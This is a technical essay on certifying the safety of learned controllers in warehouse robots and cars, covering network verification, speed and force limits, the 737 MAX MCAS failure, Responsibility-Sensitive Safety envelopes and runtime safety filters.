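If a proof is correct, no input in the set it covers can violate the proven property, however well an attacker knows the network. The attacker can still look for an input outside that set, and one is usually easy to find when the inputs are camera images.

A typical proof about an image allows every pixel value to change by a few steps out of 255. A sticker may turn the pixels it covers from white to black, which is a change of 255 steps. Ordinary changes can also be too large, such as a cloud passing over a skylight and darkening the whole image by 30 steps. The tools did very well in the competition's camera-movement task, but the camera moved by only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turned by a tiny fraction of a degree. The warehouse robot moves 10 cm between decisions at full speed, which is 10,000 times as far.

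Verifiers can model a sticker more closely by letting the pixels in one square take any value and holding the others fixed. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a square of 32 by 32 pixels has 37,249 possible positions, and each needs its own proof. The bounds also become looser because the covered pixels can vary so much. Even a complete set of proofs would apply to only one background image, and the robot's next image would differ from it.

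A verifier can't prove that "the network detects every pedestrian", because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Most proofs about image networks avoid this problem by starting from a photograph that a person has labelled and showing that similar images get the same label. They don't cover a pedestrian who isn't in any of the labelled photographs. Rueß and Burton (2022) argue more generally in *Safe AI* that certification has traditionally required a complete specification before a system operates, but engineers turn to AI mainly when they can't know the full details of the surroundings in advance.

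One reply is to describe the scene instead of the pixels. The taxiway controller in the table includes a second network that generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent other variations in the view. The verifier can then cover a range of positions in one proof. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover tape on the runway if the generator never produces any.

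Perception contracts divide the problem differently. A contract states how wrong the perception system may be, for example that its estimate of the distance to a rack is never more than 0.3 m too large in adequate light. The engineer then proves that the controller is safe for every error the contract allows. In the barrier example, the robot no longer knows the true distance x, only an estimate x̂ that may be as large as x + 0.3. If the verifier proves v ≤ x̂ − 0.8, then

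v ≤ x̂ − 0.8 ≤ x + 0.3 − 0.8 = x − 0.5,

and the robot still stops in time. The price is speed: at a distance of 1.5 m, an accurate estimate now permits only 0.7 m/s instead of 1 m/s.

This is probably the most useful form of proof for a robot with cameras, because it gives the certifier an exact requirement for the perception system. But the evidence for the contract still comes from testing, and an attacker could break the contract by taping up a pattern that makes the rack look farther away. The proof about the controller would remain correct, but its assumption would be false and the robot could hit the rack.

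### Retraining and repeated proofs

A proof applies to one particular set of weights, so a retrained network needs a new proof. For small networks this hardly matters, because the manufacturer can run the verifier again. The competition allowed six hours for all 186 ACAS Xu problems. At that rate, checking a new version of the networks every month for five years would take 15 days of computing.

For larger networks, incremental verification reuses work from the previous proof. The verifier keeps the list of splits that succeeded last time and recalculates the bounds for each case with the new weights. Suppose retraining changes the aisle-keeping network to

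u = ReLU(1.02x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − 1.02x₁).

Interval arithmetic alone now gives u ≤ 1.212, which is again too weak to prove that u is at most 1.15. Splitting on the sign of 1.02x₁ − x₂, the counterpart of the old split, gives u ≤ 1.126, so the claim still holds and the verifier didn't have to search for a new way to divide the inputs. If the weight had risen to 1.05, the true maximum would be 1.165, so the claim would be false, and the same check would expose the problem before the manufacturer sent the update to any robots.

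The saving depends on how much the network changes. Most of the old splits are likely to remain useful after a small adjustment, but different neurons may matter after extensive retraining. A new architecture may have no neurons matching the old ones, in which case the verifier has to start again.

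## Can limits on force, speed and authority be certified?

A certifier can certify that a robot's motors stay within a limit, even without understanding the network that controls them. But the limit covers only harm that depends on force or speed, and a badly worded limit can permit the accident it was meant to prevent.

### Limits downstream of the network

An actuation bound sits between the learned policy and the world. Designers can build it into the mechanics, with a gearbox that cannot turn the wheels any faster or a metal stop that an arm cannot pass. They can also put it in the motor drive, the electronics that feed the motor, or in a separate safety controller that measures wheel speed and cuts the power above a threshold. The simplest electronic version clips the command. If the policy asks for speed u and the limit is L, the drive receives

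u′ = max(−L, min(u, L)),

which lies between −L and L for every possible u. This short proof works as well for a policy with 7 billion parameters as for one with 300 neurons, because it assumes nothing about the policy. It doesn't depend on the cameras either.

The proof covers only the command, and the robot may roll down a ramp faster than commanded, so the certifier has to test the machine too. They can replace the policy with a program that always demands full speed, load the robot to its rated maximum, send it down the steepest permitted ramp and measure its speed. They can then unplug the wheel sensor and check that the robot stops. Because the limiter is a conventional device, existing functional safety standards apply to it, including their limits on failure rates. A limiter built to SIL 2 may still fail dangerously about once in a million hours, so the certificate's "never exceeds"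 holds only while the limiter works.

Limits come in three main kinds, and each leaves something open.

| Limit on | Example | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | The robot never moves faster than 0.3 m/s | Pushing against a trapped person at zero speed |
| Rate of change | Its speed never rises by more than 0.5 m/s in a second | Any speed at all, given enough time |
| Cumulative total | Its arm moves at most 10 cm before an operator confirms | A harmful movement within the first 10 cm |

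### From 160 joules to 3.6

A moving robot's kinetic energy is ½mv². At 2 m/s the 80 kg warehouse robot carries

½ × 80 × 2² = 160 J,

and with its speed capped at 0.3 m/s it carries

½ × 80 × 0.3² = 3.6 J.

That is 44 times less, and that holds even if the network fails to detect the person in front of the robot. The energy rises with the load, to 9 J at the same speed with 120 kg of goods on board, so the certificate has to state a maximum mass.

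Whether 3.6 J hurts anyone depends on what the robot hits. The best-known limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people. It allows a moving robot to touch a person as long as the force and pressure stay below limits for each part of the body. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), ISO has incorporated the specification into ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for integrating industrial robots, and made contact limits a formal requirement. The limits for 29 body regions are in an informative annex, which is not binding, so a certificate should state which values were applied.

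The method treats the body part as a spring with stiffness k. If F is the largest permissible force, the body part may absorb at most F²/2k of energy. As *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) explains, the specification assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the body part absorbs all the energy of the relative motion. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) gives the inputs to the resulting speed limit, which is

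v = F / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R.

Here m_H is the effective mass of the body part and m_R that of the robot. Suppose, for illustration, that the limit for a brief force on a shin is 260 N, and that the shin has a stiffness of 60,000 N/m and an effective mass of 75 kg. Then μ is 38.7 kg and v is about 0.17 m/s. Without padding, the robot would exceed the force limit at 0.3 m/s, with a peak force of about 460 N. A bumper that compresses by 9 mm would reduce the force to 260 N. At 2 m/s, the bumper and shin together would have to compress by a total of 60 cm, so padding can't replace the speed cap.

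The calculation applies to what the standard calls transient contact, where the person can recoil. In quasi-static contact, the robot has trapped part of the body, such as a foot against a rack. The robot's speed is then zero and the harm depends on how hard its motors keep pushing, so the robot needs a separate cap on force.

Certifiers can check limits on contact force and pressure without inspecting the network, by having the robot drive into a measuring instrument. ISO's *Test methods for measuring forces and pressures in human-robot contacts* (2023) covers the sensors, their calibration and the measurement methods.

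The limits are less certain than the measurements. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* found that volunteers began to feel pain below the ISO/TS 15066 limits and reached the most pain they could bear above them. Very few of those who reached that point had even minor bruises. A robot that meets the limits may therefore hurt people but should seldom injure them, at least if they resemble the volunteers. That condition matters because ISO (2025) excludes places open to the public from the scope of ISO 10218-2. The standard also doesn't address the risks of a robot that travels, so its contact limits can be used for the warehouse robot, but the standard alone isn't enough.

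### What a cap costs

The robot covers a 60 m aisle in 30 seconds at 2 m/s but takes 200 seconds at 0.3 m/s, so the warehouse may need almost seven times as many robots to make the same deliveries.

Better modelling can recover some of this speed for robot arms. The basic method in the final draft of ISO 10218-2 uses half the robot's mass for any contact, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024). *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) found that a constant mass generally gives lower speed limits than the arm's effective mass in a given pose and direction. Most methods also assume that contact is always possible, which slows the robot even when everybody is far away. The robot could be allowed to speed up in an empty aisle, but its limit would then depend on detecting people, a problem that belongs under behavioural envelopes.

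A robot can cause some harms with very little energy. A push of 50 N spread over a padded panel is harmless, but the same push through the corner of a metal tray can break the skin. The consultancy IBF Solutions notes that pressure limits matter most for sharp edges, while force limits usually matter for broad contact. Neither kind of limit stops a robot from spilling a hot drink or nudging somebody off a loading dock.

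A cap can also be dangerous when safety requires strong action. Suppose a carmaker limits a learned controller's braking to 3 m/s² so that a road sign altered with tape can't cause an emergency stop in fast traffic. From 20 m/s, the car would then need 67 m to stop and would hit a child who runs out 40 m ahead. Full braking at 8 m/s² would stop it in 25 m. A separate emergency brake could override the limit, but it would need its own way of telling a child from a false alarm. The warehouse robot is an easier case because braking hard rarely harms anyone there. Its designer can cap speed and pushing force and leave the brakes at full strength.

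### Robots that have to balance

Cutting the power brings a four-wheeled robot to rest, but a two-legged one may fall over. An 80 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 m as it falls releases about 630 J, almost four times the wheeled robot's kinetic energy at full speed. Capping the humanoid's joint speeds doesn't limit that energy, and may cause the fall by preventing a quick step to recover balance.

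Standards for these machines are not ready. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, a committee draft numbered ISO/CD 25785-1, covers robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power". According to the proposal to ISO, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots and ISO 10218 doesn't deal with mobility. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean publication around mid-2028. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarises a guide that looked at five ISO texts relevant to humanoid and legged robots and found that none had been published, though one, the revision of the standard for service robots, was in its final approval stage.

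Until those standards exist, a certifier can verify a humanoid's joint speeds and forces but has no agreed way to show from them that the robot is safe to stand beside.

### How a limit failed on the Boeing 737 MAX

Actuation bounds also apply to authority, meaning how far an automatic system may move a control. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX had limited authority and no learned component. Boeing added it to give the control column the heavier feel that regulations require near a stall. When a sensor reported a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down. Erroneous sensor readings activated it on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

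Early in development, MCAS could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6°. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5°, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The report cites a finding by an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, that Boeing had not updated the preliminary safety assessment to describe the extension. The panel's own submission, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes the early version of MCAS as "relatively benign" and the later one as "much more aggressive".

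Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, found that MCAS never moved the stabiliser the full 2.5° in the simulator tests behind Boeing's hazard analysis. Boeing had rated an unintended activation as "major", the level below "hazardous", because it reasoned that pilots could counter it with the elevator, the tail surface that the control column moves. Under that rating, the rules didn't require a detailed failure analysis or a second sensor.

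Even the 2.5° limit applied to each command, not to the total. MCAS moved the stabiliser by a set increment from wherever it already was. When pilots moved it back with the electric trim switch, releasing the switch reset MCAS, which could act again five seconds later. If MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5° and the pilots restore 2° each time, the stabiliser is 5° out of position after ten rounds, even though every command respects the limit. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The KNKT concluded that the accumulated error could exceed what the elevator alone could counter, which contradicted the assumption in the hazard analysis.

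Boeing engineers had discussed this in June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against his trim inputs. One wrote that a pilot could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but didn't consider it a safety issue. Boeing decided against a redesign at a review meeting two days later. Its KC-46 military tanker already had a version of MCAS that moved the stabiliser only once per activation, had less authority and used at least two sensors.

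The limit also depended on the pilots. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, found that their responses didn't match Boeing's assumptions. If a system is safe only because somebody will react correctly within seconds, its certificate rests partly on a prediction of how that person will behave.

### Wording the limit

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, approved a redesign of MCAS with much better limits (*Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020). MCAS may activate only once per high-angle event, and its commands during that event may total no more than 2.5°, even if the pilots interrupt it. It stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots still have enough elevator to control the aircraft. It also compares two sensors and ignores both if they differ by more than 5.5°.

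The same mistake is easy to make on a robot. "No command changes the speed by more than 0.1 m/s" sounds cautious, but at twenty commands a second it lets the robot go from rest to 2 m/s in one second. A certificate should limit the quantity that does the harm, which here is the robot's actual speed. If it limits a total, it should also state the period and what resets the count. A better version for the warehouse robot would be:

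*The robot's speed over the ground never exceeds 0.3 m/s, and its drive never pushes with more than 100 N, under any sequence of commands, restarts or changes of mode, with a total mass up to 200 kg and on slopes up to 3%.*

The cap on pushing force gives a trapped worker a chance of shoving the robot away, so it serves the same purpose as the aircraft's reserve of elevator. The certificate itself should include the numerical limits. A manufacturer that later wants 0.6 m/s would then need a new assessment, and the assessor would see that the energy had quadrupled.

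### Attackers who can still defeat it

A working speed limit holds against attacks as well as accidents. If the limit is 0.3 m/s, neither a smear on the lens nor a sticker designed to fool the model can make the robot exceed it, and neither can persuading the model to accept a harmful order. A failure rate is less robust, because an attacker who chooses the input can make failures far more likely than they would be by chance.

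If the gearbox limits the robot's speed, malware can't remove that limit. An attacker needs tools and time alone with the robot, or a place in the supply chain. They might fit wheels 10% larger to raise the top speed by 10%, or overload the robot so that it hits harder at the same speed. An inspector can find such changes with a tape measure and a scale, and the attacker has to repeat them on every robot.

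A software limit is only as secure as the computer it runs on. If the code that clips the command runs on the same computer as the policy, anyone who can replace the policy can probably delete that code too, on the whole fleet at once. A separate safety controller prevents this unless it accepts updates over the same network, and the Triton attack showed that intruders will target such controllers. Intruders may not even need to alter the code if the robot has a maintenance mode with a higher limit that they can switch on. A false wheel-speed reading could also hide excess speed, so the controller should compare two independent sensors. The Robot Report notes that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, which covers the robot itself, adds requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety.

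Attackers can also cause harm without tampering with the limit or exceeding it. A pattern on the wall could steer the robot into somebody standing at the edge of a loading dock, where a push at 0.3 m/s is enough to knock them off. Forged orders could park ten robots across a fire exit, all within their speed limit.

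## Can safe behaviour be defined as a set of permitted states?

Engineers can define safe behaviour as a set of permitted states, called a behavioural envelope. For a machine that brakes in a straight line, the set has an exact formula. Unlike a fixed speed cap, the envelope lets the warehouse robot travel at 2 m/s when nothing is near and makes it slow down as it approaches an obstacle. The envelope works only if the robot has accurate information about where obstacles are and how they might move.

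### When it is already too late to brake

Suppose the robot is moving at 2 m/s and is 0.8 m from a rack. It hasn't touched anything, so it still satisfies a rule that only forbids contact. But its brakes slow it by 2 m/s every second, so it needs 2²/(2 × 2) = 1.0 m to stop, and no command can now prevent the collision. Hess and colleagues call such a combination of position and speed a potential collision state. The set of permitted states has to exclude these states as well as collisions.

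Let x be the distance to the rack, v the speed and b the braking rate, and define

h(x, v) = x − v²/(2b).

The robot can still stop in time wherever h is zero or more. These states form a safe set because some available command, here full braking, always keeps the robot from harm. The set is also invariant under that command, meaning a robot that starts inside it never leaves. If the guarantee must cover disturbances such as a slope, invariance must hold for every disturbance up to a stated size.

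Nagumo's theorem gives a test for invariance that looks only at the edge of the set:

ḣ ≥ 0 wherever h = 0.

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes as the machine moves. In words, a machine at the edge must not be moving outwards. For the robot,

ḣ = −v − (v/b) · v̇,

where v̇ is the rate at which the speed changes. Full braking makes v̇ equal to −b, so ḣ is zero and the robot follows the edge until it stops just short of the rack. If it coasts, ḣ is −v and it leaves the safe set at once. The learned policy can therefore do anything it likes inside the set, provided that something applies the brakes at the edge. A barrier certificate of the kind used in neural network proofs also restricts h inside the set, so it makes the robot slow down earlier and more gently.

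### Computing a safe set

For machines that steer, slip or face moving obstacles, engineers can rarely write down the largest safe set by hand. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes it as a game in which one player chooses commands to avoid harm and the other chooses disturbances to cause it. The computer divides the possible states into a grid and works backwards from the harmful ones, marking every state from which the second player can force the machine into a harmful one. The unmarked states form the largest safe set.

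The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state. If each quantity has 100 grid values, the robot's distance and speed give 10,000 cells. A robot that can steer has two position coordinates, a heading and a speed, which give 100 million cells. One walking person adds two coordinates for position and two for velocity, which brings the total to 10¹⁶. A computer that processed a billion cells a second would need almost four months for a single pass. Engineers can reduce the computation by splitting the system into smaller parts or by refining the grid only where it matters. Hess and colleagues note that the numerical solution also introduces errors.

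Sum-of-squares methods avoid the grid. The engineer assumes that h is a polynomial of a fixed degree, and an optimiser searches for coefficients that satisfy the conditions for a safe set. To prove that a polynomial is never negative, the optimiser rewrites it as a sum of squares, as in

x² − 4x + 5 = (x − 2)² + 1.

A polynomial of degree four has 15 coefficients in two variables and 495 in eight, so the problem grows much more slowly than a grid as variables are added. But the method typically requires polynomial equations of motion, which many real machines don't have. It may also find a smaller set than necessary, which is safe but makes the robot stop sooner than it has to.

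Hess and colleagues warn that proving a set safe can take as much effort as validating the controller. But the proof is about the machine and its brakes, not the learned policy, so it remains valid when the manufacturer retrains the policy.

### The right rule with the wrong distance

Real robots also take time to react. If the delay is τ, the robot needs

d = vτ + v²/(2b)

to stop. At 2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 s and braking of 2 m/s², that is 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 m. The rule for the robot is to begin stopping whenever the distance falls to 1.5 m.

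Now suppose its sensors overstate every distance by 0.5 m. When the reading falls to 1.5 m, the rack is really 1.0 m away. The robot covers 0.5 m before the brakes act, which leaves 0.5 m for braking, and it hits the rack at

√(2² − 2 × 2 × 0.5) = √2 ≈ 1.4 m/s.

It still carries 80 J, half the energy it has at full speed, even though its log would show that it began to stop exactly when the rule required.

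The formula was correct, and the delay and the brakes matched their specifications, but the assumption that the measured distance is never greater than the true distance was false. Hess and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the system measures its state perfectly, and they acknowledge that real sensors and incomplete perception weaken the guarantee. Other assumptions can also fail. If the sensors were perfect but a dusty floor halved the braking, the robot would also hit the rack at 1.4 m/s.

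The required distance grows by the known error, as under a perception contract, and here becomes 2.0 m. A certificate could truthfully state that the robot can always stop before a stationary obstacle if it overstates distances by no more than 0.5 m, reacts within 0.25 s and brakes at 2 m/s² or more. An outside laboratory can measure the braking and the delay in an afternoon, but the limit on distance errors is much harder to establish.

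The required distance of 1.5 m also assumes that the person is stationary. Somebody who walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers 2.0 m in the 1.25 s the robot takes to stop, so the required distance rises to 3.5 m even with perfect sensors. Someone who runs needs more, so the certifier has to decide the maximum approach speed the envelope must allow for.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

On roads this decision is unavoidable. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop the cars around it from hitting it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driving-technology supplier Mobileye, argued that a car could guarantee never to be in a collision only by staying in the car park. It proposed a weaker guarantee, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which has become the best-known envelope for cars.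 A car that follows RSS should never cause an accident and should be able to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

The model turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. Its rules cover following distance, cutting in, right of way and places with limited visibility. A final rule requires the car to avoid any accident that it can avoid without causing another. The formula for following distance is

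d = [v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)]₊

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a during that time and then brakes by at least b_min, while the front car brakes by at most b_max. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop if it happens to be accelerating when the front car brakes. The last term is the distance the front car covers before it stops. If the front car is stationary and a is zero, the formula becomes the one for the warehouse robot.

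When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must make a "proper response", which is to brake at a rate of at least b_min after the response time until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always responds this way never hits the car in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked the safety of the car-following rule with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion.

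Such a proof depends on the cases it includes. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, a study funded by Intel, showed that the formula can fail when the rear car has the better brakes. It compares only where the two cars stop, so it misses collisions that happen before then. If both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, and the rear car can brake at 1 g (9.8 m/s²) but the front car at only 0.3 g, then with a response time of half a second and acceleration of up to 0.3 g, the original formula gives a safe distance of zero. The corrected formula gives 1.4 m. The original proof is correct under its assumption that the front car brakes harder, but a manufacturer who applied the formula to a sports car behind a heavily loaded lorry would get a wrong answer.

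### Who decides what is reasonable?

The RSS formula does not set values for its most important parameters. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, from the documentation for a software library that implements RSS, suggests a response time of 1 s for the automated car, acceleration of up to 3.5 m/s², and braking of at least 4 m/s² for the rear car and at most 8 m/s² for the front car. The table shows how the required gap between two cars at 50 km/h changes when one of these assumptions changes.

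| Assumption | Required gap at 50 km/h |
|---|---|
| Intel's suggested values | 41 m |
| The rear car takes 2 s to respond | 77 m |
| The front car may stop instantly | 53 m |
| The front car may brake at 12 m/s² | 45 m |
| The rear car doesn't accelerate before it braking begins | 26 m |
| The rear car always brakes at 8 m/s² or more | 22 m |

According to Intel's documentation, modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s², so the suggested limit of 8 m/s² describes how hard other drivers are expected to brake, not how hard their cars can. The sideways limits are even stricter. To let two cars 2 m wide drive next to each other in lanes 3 m wide, the library uses an assumed maximum sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s² for each car, which an ordinary swerve exceeds.

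Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set these values. The closest thing to an agreed answer is IEEE 2846, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in April 2022. According to the working group's web page, *WG*, the standard lists the minimum assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users that developers must consider in given scenarios. It is technology-neutral, so developers can use RSS or another model. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on finding suitable values for the assumptions, which leaves much of the choice to developers.

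The standard excludes errors in perception and prediction, and states that it doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system. If a car kept the correct distance according to a faulty sensor, as the robot did, and then crashed, the cause would be outside the standard's scope.

Industry has had a large role in this work. A status report from IEEE (2022) names Jack Weast, of Intel, as the outgoing chair, with an acting chair from Waymo and a secretary from Uber. These companies know the technology well, and they also benefit if their cars can drive closer together. Engineers can measure how hard drivers usually brake, but a public authority is better placed to decide how much delay society should accept to protect against the rare driver who brakes harder, because that is a judgement about tolerable risk.

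### Caution and traffic flow

A gap of 41 m is large for city traffic. Intel's documentation mentions a German rule of thumb that gives 25 m at 50 km/h. If every car is 4.5 m long, a lane at that speed carries about 1,700 cars an hour with gaps of 25 m but only 1,090 with gaps of 41 m. Other drivers are also more likely to cut into larger gaps, and each time the automated car has to drop back again.

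*Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (Hassanin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested RSS on 6,146 episodes of car-following recorded on freeways in Shanghai, including 223 near-crashes. The paper found RSS overly conservative, but RSS made at least 80% of the near-crashes less severe than with human drivers. The paper then replaced the assumption that the rear car might accelerate as hard as possible with the car's actual acceleration a moment earlier, and added a gap for stationary cars. The modified version allowed higher speeds and shorter distances and, with one of the two controllers tested, raised the average minimum time to collision from 1.65 s to 4.08 s in most of the near-crashes.

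This change helps so much because the assumed acceleration accounts for 15 m of the 41 m gap in the table. Intel considered a similar change, which would have used the car's own intentions, but decided against it because the software would have to know about every unintended acceleration, for example on a downhill slope. Shortening the gap this way makes the proof depend on one more measurement.

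*A Right-of-Way Based Strategy to Implement Safe and Efficient Driving* (2019) argued that the original RSS strategy did not make traffic efficient enough, and proposed assigning the right of way at junctions without traffic lights. In its simulations, this balanced safety and efficiency. The approach relies on vehicles interacting and communicating with each other, so it is less useful when some of them can't or won't cooperate.

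Mobileye responded to the worry about traffic flow by proposing earlier, gentler braking. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) applies RSS to cars with human drivers. Existing emergency brakes typically act only one or two seconds before a collision, whereas the proposed system starts to slow the car as soon as the gap becomes unsafe. Existing systems eliminate roughly 64% of front-to-rear crashes. Based on what current sensors can do, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimated that the proposed system would eliminate about 99%. Gentle braking makes the ride smoother, but it also lengthens the stopping distance, so it does not reduce the required gap.

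Weather makes the trade-off much sharper. At 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculate a gap of 40.5 m for a rear car that brakes at 0.6 g or more behind a car that brakes at up to 1 g. If the rear car may be on ice and the front car may have excellent grip, the gap is 727 m. A single worst-case value for all conditions would require the 727 m gap even on a summer day, which no operator would accept.

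One proposal is to divide the operating conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry road or an icy hill, and prove safety separately for each. The car then chooses the region that matches its surroundings. This allows shorter following distances in good weather and separates the proofs from the uncertainty about whether the car has chosen correctly. The certifier still needs evidence for that choice, because a car that mistakes black ice for wet asphalt will keep a following distance that was proved safe for wet asphalt, not for ice.

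### Hostile drivers in simulation

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability models collision avoidance as a game against an opponent. If the measurements are right and the opponent stays within the assumed limits, none of its possible movements can force a collision. An attacker therefore has to break one of these assumptions or cause harm without a collision.

In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car to collide with a self-driving one. They then replayed each collision with the hostile car on the same path and an RSS model controlling the self-driving car's brakes. RSS would have avoided 97.1% of the collisions in city traffic, 80.9% on Chinese highways and 70.7% at German roundabouts. The roundabout figure is lower partly because braking alone can't prevent many collisions between cars that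 approach from the side.

These figures probably overstate the protection RSS gives against a determined driver. The hostile car couldn't change its path when RSS took over, and it was meant to cause collisions that a careful driver could avoid. RSS braking would have prevented only 6.1%, 15.0% and 44.8% of the collisions from three other attack generators, although many of those attacks involved physically implausible driving. The main tests also used only one hostile vehicle at a time and included no pedestrians or cyclists.

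### Which attackers can defeat an envelope?

An envelope gives good protection against harmful instructions. If a worker instructs the warehouse robot to drive at a colleague, the stopping rule still applies, because it depends on distance and speed, not on which instructions the model follows. But an envelope, like a speed cap, doesn't prevent the robot from blocking a fire exit.

Attacks on perception are much more serious. If the envelope gets its distances from the same cameras and network as the policy, one printed pattern can cause errors in both. A separate lidar can measure distance correctly despite the pattern, but a mirror or a laser can corrupt its readings. The attacker doesn't have to hide the obstacle completely, since an error of half a metre is enough to cause a collision.

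An attacker with access to the software may be able to weaken the safety check by changing only the RSS parameters, without altering the policy or the formula. Intel's library treats these parameters as configuration values so that developers can adjust them easily. If somebody raises the assumed minimum braking from 4 to 8 m/s², the required gap at 50 km/h falls from 41 m to 22 m. A car that brakes at only 4 m/s² would then be 19 m short of the gap it needs in the worst case. A certificate should therefore list the parameter values, and the manufacturer should protect them as carefully as the code.

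Other road users can attack an envelope without any equipment. A driver who knows that the car behind sets its gap for braking of at most 8 m/s² can brake at 12 m/s². In the formula's worst case, where the rear car first accelerates and then brakes at only 4 m/s², the rear car would hit the front car at about 20 km/h despite keeping its full 41 m gap. Under RSS, the rear car would not be responsible, so the certified claim that it never causes an accident would remain true even if its passengers were hurt.

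The system's caution is even easier to exploit. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, note that pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers often impede automated vehicles at intersections, without any suggestion of malice. Two people could trap the warehouse robot by standing in front of it and behind it. The same trick could hold a robotaxi in place while somebody threatens its passenger. A remote operator could call for help, but if the car relaxed its envelope whenever people seemed to be exploiting its caution, attackers could learn to trigger that exception.

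## Can a runtime monitor carry the safety claim?

A runtime monitor can carry a safety claim for a learned controller if it has its own reliable measurements and a dependable way to make the machine safe. The certifier can then focus on a small component instead of proving the learned policy safe. The argument is much weaker when the monitor and the policy share a sensor, because an error in that sensor's readings is likely to affect both.

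### Propose, check, take over

The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which control engineers developed in the 1990s. On the warehouse robot, the learned policy proposes a speed and a steering angle. The monitor calculates where that command would take the robot by the next check and whether the robot could still stop from there. If it could, the command goes to the motors unchanged. If not, a switch replaces the policy with a backup controller that only brakes.

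Hess and colleagues call this a switching safety filter. It leaves the policy unrestricted inside a safe set and applies the backup at the edge. The robot travelling at 2 m/s needs 1.0 m to stop, so in theory the filter can intervene as late as 1.0 m from the rack. But if the monitor checks twenty times a second, the robot travels 10 cm between checks, so the filter has to intervene at 1.1 m, or earlier if the brakes respond slowly.

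The backup needs a safe state it can reach. A wheeled robot can stop. For machines that can't stop safely, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives alternatives such as circling for aeroplanes and safe orbits for spacecraft. A two-legged robot that may fall when it loses power has no backup this simple.

The designer also has to decide when the monitor returns control to the policy. If it does so as soon as the danger passes, a policy that keeps commanding full speed will drive the robot back to the edge of the safe region, and the robot will repeatedly lurch forwards and brake, which engineers call chattering. The monitor can instead keep the backup in control until some release condition holds, such as a clear path or a supervisor's approval, but the robot then loses more working time.

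### The smallest correction

A filter can avoid chattering by correcting commands earlier and more gently. It needs a control barrier function, a function h that is zero or more throughout the safe set and for which some available command u always satisfies

ḣ(u) ≥ −α(h),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that command, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. This is the condition that barrier certificates in network proofs impose on a fixed controller to keep the machine inside the safe set. Here the policy may propose anything, and at every step the filter chooses the permitted command nearest to the proposal:

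minimise ½‖u − u_policy‖², subject to ḣ(u) ≥ −α(h).

For the robot and the rack, h is the distance minus the stopping distance. Let u be the robot's acceleration and take α(h) = h. At 2 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by 2 m/s every second, the inequality becomes

u ≤ h − 2.

At 3 m from the rack, h is 2, so the robot may hold its speed but not increase it. At 2 m it must brake at 1 m/s² or more, and at 1 m it must brake fully. If the policy proposes holding speed at 2 m, the filter commands braking at 1 m/s² instead. If the policy proposes braking at 1.5 m/s², the filter does not change the command.

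Hess and colleagues simulated both filters with a vehicle that approaches an obstacle at 6 m/s under a controller that never brakes. The switching filter intervenes at the last possible moment, 3.6 m from the obstacle, and brakes at the maximum of 5 m/s². With their settings, the barrier filter starts to slow the vehicle gently at 6.6 m, so the ride is smoother but the filter overrides the controller 3 m earlier.

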